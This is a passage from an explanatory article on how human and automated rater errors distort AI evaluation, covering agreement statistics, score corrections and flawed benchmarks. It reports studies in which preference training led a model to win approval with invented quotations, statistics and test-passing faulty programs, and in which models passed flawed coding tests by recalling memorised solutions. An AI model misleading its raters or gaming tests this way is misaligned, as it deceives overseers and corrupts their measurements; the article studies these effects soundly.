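| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A false positive here is a wrong output that the rater accepts. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that rate can't be due to harder questions. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share that were correct.

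Raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs the second time. But the errors in the model's outputs had become harder to spot. The model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, or with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the student wrote.

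Even before the training, the story raters were wrong on more than 40% of questions with two options. They had three minutes to judge stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than most people can read in that time. They had to rely heavily on the model's argument, so raters with more time might be much harder to mislead.

### Why the error rate changes when the rater does not

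Selecting outputs for approval can raise the false positive rate without any change in the rater. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers contain an obvious mistake, which raters overlook 5% of the time, and the other 20% contain a subtle mistake, which raters overlook 80% of the time. Raters then accept 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20% of all wrong answers.

Now suppose the developer keeps only the answers that one rater has approved, and asks a second rater to check them.

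| | Share with an obvious mistake | Share with a subtle mistake | Wrong answers a rater accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that one rater has approved | 20% | 80% | 65% |

The second rater is as skilled as the first, but accepts 65% of the wrong answers because the first has already removed most of the easy ones. Training on approval can have a similar effect, because it makes a model more likely to produce whatever raters accepted. In signal detection terms, wrong answers look more like correct ones, so the rater's d′ falls even though their eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same.

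Selection doesn't always have a large effect, as fingerprint researchers found when they searched a larger database for lookalikes. The effect depends on how many deceptive items there are to find. A fingerprint database contains only prints that people have, but training an AI can create new kinds of convincing mistakes.

Researchers disagree about how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the original experiment and found that it cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the stories at all. The language model therefore had little chance to learn correct answers and could increase its reward only by sounding right. When asked about this,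 the original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

They then repeated the training that used general preferences, with full stories and a newer language model. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer showed signs of gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the stories again, most of the gain in accuracy vanished but that problem did not return, so the newer model or another of their changes must explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the other story experiment. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not rerun that training with a fix.

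Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the part with human raters. People in the original experiment accepted more wrong answers after the model's training, whatever was odd about that training. So the experiment is good evidence that a false positive rate measured on one set of outputs can be far too low for another, but weak evidence about how much a commercial chatbot's training misleads people.

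Zhu and colleagues found something similar in automated judges. They compared an open model's answers to school mathematics problems before and after a different form of preference training, focusing on wrong answers that the judges accepted when they saw only the answer. When the judges also saw the explanation, they caught 72% of these mistakes before the training and 60% after it. The fall is smaller than the changes Wen and colleagues measured, and nobody has shown that people would have missed the same mistakes.

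A developer who relies on raters can check for this by retesting them on outputs from each new version of the model. The test should include wrong answers that other raters have already approved, since raters are most likely to miss those.

### Agreement without an answer key

Many ratings can be checked only against another rater's judgement. This was the case for the HealthBench physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Where only two physicians judged, a disagreement rate that high implies an average error rate of at least 11%, provided that every criterion had a right answer.

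How much people agree depends heavily on what they have to decide, even when they read the same text. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what chatbots do when a user disputes an answer. Two experts independently labelled 100 of the replies. They gave the same label to 97% of the replies when deciding whether the chatbot had apologised (kappa 0.91), but to only 69% when deciding whether it had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim (kappa 0.54).

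Most of the second kind of disagreement was about degree. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", kappa rose to 0.67. These experts could therefore judge whether a chatbot had backed down more reliably than they could judge by how much. A study that needs to know only whether the chatbot backed down should ask raters only that.

Similar levels of agreement can hide different mistakes. The researchers' automated judge had a kappa of 0.52 with one of the experts, close to the 0.54 between the two experts, and they took this as a sign that the four-way distinction was hard for anyone. But when both experts gave a reply the same label, the judge chose that label only 44.9% of the time. These should have been the clearer cases, so the difficulty of the distinction can't be the whole explanation.

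Raters may disagree because each one is erratic or because they consistently apply different rules. Averaging several ratings helps with the first problem, while the second requires a clearer definition. Asking the same raters to rate the same items again would show which problem is present. Alnasser and colleagues held only one round of labelling, so the 31% of replies on which their experts differed could include either kind of disagreement.

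If raters' random slips are unrelated, two people can agree closely only if each would give similar scores when rating the same answers again. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a small language model on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967. If the same people had scored the answers again, their new scores should have correlated with their earlier ones at least about that strongly on average.

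### One rater or the average of nine?

Tiwari also reports a reliability of 0.996 for the same ratings. The first figure describes one rater and the second describes the average of all nine. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other, where *r* is the correlation between single raters and *k* is the number of raters in the average:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

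For the nine raters, this is 9 × 0.967 / (1 + 8 × 0.967) = 8.703 / 8.736 = 0.996.

The formula follows from splitting each score into a part that all the raters share and a part specific to one rater. If the total variance is 1, the shared part has a variance of *r* and the individual part has a variance of 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* raters divides the individual part's variance by *k* but doesn't change the shared part's. The reliability of the average is the shared part's fraction of its variance, *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to the formula above. The formula assumes that the raters are equally good and that their individual parts are unrelated.

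The right figure depends on how the ratings will be used. The 0.996 estimates how closely the average scores would match those from nine other people of the same kind, so it measures how stable Tiwari's reference scores are. The 0.967 is the relevant figure for a developer who plans to hire one such person to score new answers. The difference is small because these raters are so consistent. If single raters correlated at only 0.3, the average of nine would have a reliability of 0.79, and quoting that figure for a single rater would greatly overstate their reliability.

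Comparisons with a machine need the same care. Tiwari compared two small automated judges with the nine-person average, and found correlations of 0.28 and 0.34. The fair human comparison is how well one person's scores match the average of the other eight, which works out at about 0.98. (Both judges gave exactly the same score three times running to more than 90% of the answers, so they were consistently out of step with people.)

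Even the correlation of 0.967 is specific to these answers, because a correlation depends on how much the answers differ in quality as well as on how precise the raters are. Suppose each rater's individual deviations have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 27 points, the correlation between raters will be 27² / (27² + 5²) = 0.967. If the answers come from a better model and their quality has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same raters will have a correlation of 0.5. Tiwari tested a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards. If it produced a mixture of sensible and hopeless answers, high agreement would have been easy to reach.

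Neither figure shows whether the scores are right, because the shared part includes shared mistakes. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment makes it possible to see how much this matters, because they knew which programs worked. Two students' judgements of the same program had a correlation of 0.63, while a student's judgement and the program's actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49. If all the students were alike, averaging more of them would have these effects:

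| Students in the average | Reliability of the average | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Ratings from nine students would look excellent by the usual measure of reliability but would still be a mediocre guide to which programs worked. Adding students averages out their individual mistakes, but not the mistakes they share, such as failing to test a program with large numbers.

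### Suggested labels and suspected authors

Raters of AI outputs are open to suggestion, as people were when pairs of faces came already labelled as matching or not. To save time, companies often have a language model label an item first and ask a person to check it. An opinion article by the software engineer Spurthi Tallam in the Hindustan Times describes a controlled study of this practice, presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) labelled subjective material with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions made them more confident and shifted their answers towards the model's, but did not make them faster. When the researchers then scored the same model against those answers, it appeared to perform much better.

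The article gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen on a yes-or-no question with a right answer. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, a rater working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 62% of items. If the rater sees the model's answers first and accepts them without checking on a random quarter of the items, agreement rises to 71.5%. The model seems almost ten points better, but only because the rater copied some of its answers, which also lowered the rater's own accuracy to 77.5%.

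Researchers can measure how much a model's suggestions sway raters without knowing the right answers. They give the same items to two randomly chosen groups of raters, show the suggestions to only one group, and compare how often each group agrees with the model. Labels for testing the model should come from the group that did not see its suggestions.

People's beliefs about the author can also affect their judgements. Ramos describes an experiment in which 21 women exchanged messages with either a person or a chatbot. Participants who knew in advance that their partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. The difference is large, but it comes from a small sample. Unlike the labels on faces, which favoured one answer and left accuracy about the same, this warning favoured neither answer. It may have helped because people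 knew there was something to look for.

Raters' beliefs about who wrote a text could also affect how they rate its quality. The cleanest test is to show two groups the same text, telling one that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did. Any difference in the ratings must then come from the label. Comparing ratings of unlabelled human and AI texts doesn't measure this effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study of poetry in which readers identified the author correctly only 46.6% of the time, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Because those readers couldn't reliably tell which poems were AI-written, the result doesn't show how an "AI" label would have changed their ratings.

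Raters may still guess who wrote a text when the label is removed. A reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote an answer may mark it down, even if the suspicion is wrong. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* leaves open whether the Amazon reviewers who flag books as machine-written are right. Researchers can ask raters afterwards who they think wrote each text, and check whether the ratings match those guesses more closely than they match the actual authorship. Even a closer match would not show that the guesses caused the ratings, since a rater may decide that a text is by an AI because it seems bad.

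### What papers report

Readers can judge a set of human ratings only if the paper describes how the raters worked and how far they agreed. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people rated long texts written by language models. Only 46% of these papers reported how far the raters agreed. Among those that reported using more than one rater, 51% did.

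Other basic facts were often missing. Almost a quarter of the papers did not give the number of raters, about half did not include the raters' instructions, and only about 30% explained how disagreements were settled. Papers most often used three raters, and the median sample size, among papers that gave one, was 170 items. With 170 items, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Only 9% of the papers reported statistical measures of this kind, and none had calculated beforehand how many items they would need.

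These figures also come from human raters. Five people read the papers. Three of them first practised on five papers that the other two had also labelled, and on yes-or-no questions they matched the answers those two had agreed on 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The 46% share of papers that report agreement is therefore approximate. Mei and colleagues were also lenient, giving a paper credit for any information, however inadequate.

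Reporting seems to have improved. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a review in which 18% of 135 papers included an analysis of agreement. *LongEval* (2023) reviewed 44 papers on summarising long documents and found agreement figures in 12 of them, or 27%. The three reviews covered different kinds of paper, which may explain part of the rise.

A paper can reasonably omit an agreement figure if its raters discussed each item until they reached a joint answer, because their agreement at the end means little. In most other cases, if researchers published every rater's individual answers, readers could calculate the agreement themselves and test for lenient raters or shared mistakes. Two of the 44 papers in *LongEval* had published these answers.

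## What does rater error do to an AI system's measured score?

Developers often score an AI system by how often its answers match human raters' labels. When the label on a yes-or-no question is wrong, the system loses a mark for answering correctly and gains one for making the same mistake as the rater.

Suppose the system is right on a share *a* of the items and the labels are right on a share *r*. If the system's mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes, the formula for how often two raters agree also shows how often the system matches the labels:

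measured agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If the labels are right 90% of the time, this gives:

| System's true accuracy | System and label both right | Both wrong | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |

Two raters who are each right 90% of the time would agree with each other on 82% of items. A perfect system would agree with either rater on 90% of items, so agreement between raters is not an upper limit on a system's score.

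Wrong labels also shrink the measured gap between systems. Each extra point of true accuracy adds only 2r − 1 points to the score, or 0.8 points when r is 0.9. Suppose a developer tests two systems on separate questions, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 85%. With perfect labels, the developer would need about 350 answers per system for the gap to reach two standard errors. With labels that are 90% accurate, the scores would be 82% and 78%, and the developer would need about 800 answers per system.

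If a question has N possible answers and all the wrong ones are equally likely, the second term of the formula becomes (1 − a)(1 − r) / (N − 1), because the system's answer and the label will often differ when both are wrong. For questions with open-ended numerical answers, this term is close to zero and the score is roughly a × r.

Lehner (2014), in *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings*, objects that scoring a system by its agreement with experts assumes the experts are more accurate than the system. He cites research in which simple formulas outperformed experts at complex judgements. He instead estimates the raters' accuracy from how often they agree, calculates how probable each answer is, and then solves the formula above for the system's accuracy. In one simulation, three raters who were each right 60% of the time sorted 5,000 cases into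 five categories. The method's estimates for a system with 90% accuracy clustered tightly around 90%. But the simulation assumed that the raters made mistakes independently of each other and of the system, which is often untrue of real raters.

### When a system makes the raters' mistakes

If 90% of the labels are correct, a system that always gives the right answer scores only 90% against them. A system that reproduces every label, including the mistakes, scores 100%, although only 90% of its answers are correct.

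Most systems would repeat only some of the mistakes. If *s* is the share of mislabelled items on which a system gives the same wrong answer as the label, then for yes-or-no questions:

measured score − true accuracy = (1 − r)(2s − 1)

The score is too high if the system repeats more than half of the labels' mistakes, and too low if it repeats fewer. Two systems that differ in this respect can end up in the wrong order. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 items have the wrong label:

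| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 900 correctly labelled items | 855 | 882 |
| Right answers on the 100 mislabelled items | 95 | 20 |
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 90.2% |
| Wrong answers that match a wrong label | 5 | 80 |
| Measured score | 86.0% | 96.2% |

System B makes almost twice as many mistakes as system A but scores ten points higher.

A reversal is less likely when systems are weak, because weak systems tend to differ mainly on the correctly labelled items. If system A were right on only 720 of those 900 items and system B on 630, A would still score higher, by 72.5% to 71%. Strong systems get nearly all of the 900 right, so their order depends mostly on the 100 mislabelled ones. A system that gets all 900 right can only raise its score by giving more wrong answers. Apart from luck, any score above the labels' accuracy shows that the system has reproduced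 some of the labelling errors.

AI systems can learn such mistakes from training data. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) explains that human labelling errors are related to the text being labelled, so a model can learn the pattern. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates how much different kinds of error in training labels reduce a classifier's accuracy. Random errors in 3.5% of the labels would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points, while confusing one category with a similar one in the same share of labels would lower it by about 1.3 points. A developer who takes training and test labels from the same raters may not see the loss, because the test labels will tend to contain the same confusions.

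Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for this effect in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged labels that contradicted a trained model's predictions, and five crowdworkers checked each flagged item that the researchers sent them. On average, about half the flags were real errors. The researchers estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten test sets, and about 6% in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

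Larger image models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, which shows that systems learn labelling mistakes. On ImageNet, the researchers calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by just 6%. However, correcting the errors actually present did not change the models' ranking.

*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether language models understand how much time and memory programs need, gives a reason why label errors often leave rankings unchanged. Every model is scored against the same wrong labels, so the errors lower all the scores together and largely cancel out in comparisons. In a simulation with 15% of the labels corrupted, treating the errors as separate for each model overstated the random variation in the gap between two models' scores by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. But the errors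 cancel only if the models are about equally likely to repeat them. Systems A and B were scored against the same 100 wrong labels, and their order still reversed because B repeated 80 of the mistakes and A repeated five.

The problem is worse when the raters are unreliable. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied ratings of classroom teaching quality, on which even experts had very low reliability. By standard measures, one family of models achieved "super-human" results. Such results are easier to achieve when raters often disagree with each other. If two raters are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make mistakes independently, they agree on only 58% of items. A system that is right 80% of the time will match a rater on 62%, and one that has learned the raters' common mistakes could match them even more often without being more accurate than they are.

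Using methods that allow for unreliable labels, Hardy found racial biases in both the models' and the humans' ratings, and found models that relied on spurious correlations. Hardy estimates that adding labels from GPT models to the human ratings would have made the ratings worse, while the "super-human" models could have cut human costs by 80% on some tasks and reduced bias. A model's high agreement with the experts was not enough to show where it would help.

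### Correcting a pass rate

Raters often judge a system's answers directly, passing those that seem correct. The system's score is then the share that they pass, which includes correct answers that they recognise and wrong answers that they miss:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

A correct answer counts as the positive case here. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

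true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Goldberg, in *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It*, applies this to people who check an algorithm's output. Suppose 70% of the output is correct, and the raters have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. They will pass 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 64.5% of it. For 1,000 items, the usual margin of error is about three points either way, which is too narrow to include the true 70%. The correction recovers it:

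(0.645 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.595 / 0.85 = 70%

The corrected rate depends heavily on the assumed error rates. The table shows how it changes, for the same observed 64.5%, when sensitivity and specificity are each up to five points higher or lower.

| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 85% | 73% | 74% | 76% |
| Sensitivity 90% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
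| Sensitivity 95% | 64% | 66% | 68% |

The possible scores run from 64% to 76%. Sensitivity matters more than specificity here because most answers are correct, so the raters have more chances to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one.

Developers estimate the error rates by having raters judge items with known answers. Suppose they use n₁ correct answers and n₀ wrong ones, and the raters then judge n new answers. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is:

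[ p(1 − p)/n + t² × se(1 − se)/n₁ + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/n₀ ] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, t the true rate, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. With 1,000 new answers and 200 known answers of each kind, Goldberg's example has a 95% margin of error of about five points either way. Even an unlimited number of new answers would reduce this only to 3.7 points, because the raters' error rates would still be uncertain. The correction is still worthwhile in this case, because it cut the typical error from about six points to less than three in Goldberg's simulations, which used these numbers.

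If the 400 known answers come from experts the developer trusts, it would be simpler to have those experts grade 400 randomly chosen answers and leave out the ordinary raters. The margin of error would then be 4.6 points. Ordinary raters become useful only if they can judge many more than 1,000 answers cheaply.

The correction can also fail to give a usable result. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried to correct an automated judge's verdicts on whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main results. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two experimental conditions had a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage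 points, too wide to show which condition did better.

More known answers would narrow such an interval, but they wouldn't help if the error rates differed on the new items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether the points in pairs of reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 test pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The researchers used these figures to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, including pairs in which people had written both reviews. The test included no such pairs, and the researchers call the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested". That assumption is also doubtful for human raters, whose criterion may shift when wrong answers become rarer.

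### When human labels check an automated judge

An automated judge can grade far more answers than people can, but it makes errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using the Rogan–Gladen correction to adjust the scores for those errors. Developers usually estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its grades with those of human raters, so the raters' own errors affect the correction.

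Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly, human raters have 90% sensitivity and specificity, an automated judge has 95% for both, and their mistakes are unrelated.

1. The automated judge passes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the answers.
2. Human raters would pass 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.
3. The developer compares the judge with the human labels, and concludes that its sensitivity is 92.6% and its specificity 67.3%.
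4. The corrected score is (0.77 + 0.673 − 1) / (0.926 + 0.673 − 1) = 74%.

The correction moved the score from 77% to 74%, further from the true 80%, because the developer treated human labels as the truth. A correction made this way always gives the pass rate that human raters would have given on the same kind of answers. It replaces the automated judge's errors with the raters' errors, which makes the score worse if the judge is more accurate than they are.

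The judge's specificity looks so poor because human raters reject 26% of the answers, and almost a third of those are correct. The judge rightly passes most of these correct answers, but the developer counts each pass as a mistake. This effect grows as the system improves. If the system were right 95% of the time, most of the answers that raters rejected would be correct, and the same judge would appear to have a specificity of only 34%.

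*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) points out that error rates calculated this way measure agreement with the human rater rather than correctness. It shows that a second correction can fix this if the human error rates are known. In the example, the corrected score is (0.74 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 80%. But measuring the human error rates requires answers whose correctness is already established, and the measurement adds its own uncertainty.

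Even with perfect human labels, an automated judge may not reduce the number of labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, and used the answer key in place of human checks. They compared the number of human labels a developer would need to calibrate each judge with the number needed if people checked a random sample of answers directly. Calibrating the judge took fewer labels in only six of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none on a second benchmark, whose questions included images.

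A judge can be right most of the time and still be of little use for estimating a system's score. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have been right equally often. A judge's usefulness depends on sensitivity + specificity − 1, the number that the correction divides by. If it is small, any uncertainty in the observed rate or the error rates becomes much larger in the corrected score.

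A judge's error rates measured on one system's answers also may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that they can differ greatly. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 for a judge that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large's added up to 1.38 for answers from the model Qwen 2.5, but only 1.09 for answers from Gemma 3.

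Correcting one system's score with error rates measured on another system can make a comparison worse. In a hypothetical example, a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70% on answers from system C, which is right 60% of the time, so it passes 60% of them. On answers from system D, which is right 70% of the time, the judge has the same specificity but a sensitivity of only 65%, perhaps because D words its answers in an unusual way, so it passes 54.5% of them. Correcting both scores with the error rates from system C leaves C at 60% and puts D at 49%. The uncorrected scores already ranked the systems in the wrong order, and the correction doubled the gap. Fiedler found a real case in which this kind of correction gave a negative difference with high confidence when the true difference was positive.

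One alternative is prediction-powered inference. The developer takes the human pass rate on a small sample of the system's answers and adjusts it according to how much the automated judge's pass rate on all the answers differs from its pass rate on that sample. This avoids dividing by a small number. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) showed that a version of this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for yes-or-no labels. However, the method normally requires new human labels for each system.

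*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge's error rates in the calculation but restricts them to a plausible range, based on a small set of human labels. If people identify 20 failures and the judge catches 16 of them, the method limits its sensitivity to between roughly 67% and 87%. With 160 out of 200, the range narrows to about 76–83%. The method then finds the failure rate, and the error rates within these limits, that best fit both the human labels and the judge's much larger set of labels.

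This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and by up to about 30% when Shen and colleagues also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. But they treat those labels as correct. If the raters are consistently wrong in the same way, the limits will be in the wrong place, and collecting more labels will narrow them without correcting the error.

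### When the answer key is wrong

Some benchmarks have answer keys that experts wrote and checked, so no rater needs to judge each response, but these keys can also contain many mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a new version in June, after human review. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

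According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar. We would expect this if the models seldom repeated the answer key's mistakes. When the answer could be almost any number or formula, a model is unlikely to match the key's wrong answer by chance, so a faulty problem lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

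SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, uses automatic tests instead of an answer key. The tests come from the change that a human programmer made to fix the original problem. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. In one case, the tests required a function with a specific name that was not in the problem description.

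OpenAI also found evidence that models were passing faulty tests because they had been trained on the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A programmer who solved the problem correctly without having seen the original change would probably have failed the tests.

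The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full 500, and the other 362 could contain more. Checking a system's failures is a good way to find faulty reference answers, especially when the system is accurate. If 3% of labels are wrong and a system's mistakes are unrelated to them, wrong labels account for about 7% of the apparent failures when the system is right 70% of the time, and about 75% when it is right 99% of the time. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, disputed labels accounted for only 11% of the classifier's apparent mistakes.

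But rechecking only the failures makes the system look better than it is, because it never finds the mistakes that the system and the reference share. Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* makes this argument about human labels. Comparing a system with imperfect labels tends to understate its accuracy, but correcting the labels only where the two disagree overstates it. The following invented example has 100 wrong labels among 1,000 yes-or-no items:

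| | Items | Counted as right at first | Counted as right after rechecking failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right, label right | 855 | 855 | 855 |
| System right, label wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| System wrong, label wrong | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System wrong, label right | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 915 | 955 |

The system is right on 895 items, or 89.5%. The audit raises its score from 91.5% to 95.5%, which makes it six points too high instead of two. The auditors find wrong labels in 40 of the 85 failures (47%), far above the true rate of 10% for the whole test. If they assume that all the other labels are right, they will estimate the rate for the whole test at only 4%.

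The auditors can solve this by also rechecking a random sample of the apparent successes. If they recheck 200 of the 915, they can expect to find about 13 that the system and the label both got wrong. Scaled up to all 915, that is about 60 shared mistakes, which brings the estimated accuracy back to 89.5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 86% to 93%. This assumes that the auditors don't share the raters' misconceptions.

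A later audit shows that tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder set called SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks for review. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault that the reviewing engineers cited most often was that incomplete solutions could pass the tests. The AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

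The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score only 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those solutions may have been good, but we can't tell how many from the score alone.

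## What should an AI be compared with when raters legitimately disagree?

Correcting a score for rater error makes sense only if the question has a right answer. Suppose a social media company asks ten people whether a post is "dehumanising", and six say yes. If there is a right answer, at least four of them made a mistake. If there isn't, perhaps none of them did, and a system that answers "no" isn't necessarily wrong.

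### Noise or a difference of view

The case for treating disagreement as noise is strongest when the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A tumour is either there or not, whatever radiologists think of the scan, so recording the minority's opinion as an alternative perspective would not help the patient. If five radiologists are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as more independent voters are added, provided each is right more often than not.

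If 60% of people find a joke funny, the other 40% are not mistaken about their own amusement. Asking more people gives a more precise estimate of the 60%, but doesn't bring it closer to 100%. A majority vote would label the joke "funny" and hide the 40% who disagreed. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that researchers were wrong to assume that every item has one correct label, and that disagreement contains useful information. Barbara Plank made a similar case in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022).

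The dehumanising post could belong with the tumour or with the joke. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, point out that a platform may believe its policy settles every case. A post then either breaks the rule or doesn't, and a 60% vote means that it's hard to tell which. Or the platform may treat the policy as general guidance, so that a post is somewhat dehumanising if 60% of people think so and very dehumanising if 90% do. The ratings are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them won't show which interpretation is right, and the platform has to decide what its policy means.

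Some disagreement comes from the question itself. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous questions, which lack the context needed to work out what a speaker meant, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Researchers can often reduce this disagreement by adding the missing context or defining the concept. If raters still disagree, they may have different values.

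### Asking the same people again

Repeat ratings can show how much of the disagreement is random. Ten raters might split six to four because each of them is unsure and says yes 60% of the time, or because six firmly believe yes and four firmly believe no. If researchers ask again a month later, the unsure raters will repeat their answers only 52% of the time, while the firm raters will always repeat theirs.

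Most groups are a mixture. Suppose each rater has a settled view on each item but sometimes slips and gives the opposite answer, at the same rate for every rater and item. If *s* is how often raters agree with themselves and *b* is how often two different raters agree, then:

agreement without slips = ½ [1 + (2b − 1) / (2s − 1)]

If raters repeat 82% of their own answers and agree with each other on 58% of items, perfectly attentive raters would agree on ½ (1 + 0.16 / 0.64) = 62.5% of items. They would still disagree on the other 37.5%, so closer supervision would barely help.

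Raters can be consistent and still be mistaken. The raters who thought they could choose only one category of harm would have repeated their answers. Researchers can test for this by explaining the rule and asking again, which should remove disagreements caused by a misreading but usually not those caused by different values. They also need to leave enough time between the two sessions for raters to forget their earlier answers.

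The same check is worth running on automated judges. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that language models gave inconsistent scores when they rated the same material repeatedly, and in the worst cases almost arbitrary ones. Some of the disagreement between an automated judge and human raters may therefore come from the judge's own inconsistency.

### Scoring against one rater at a time

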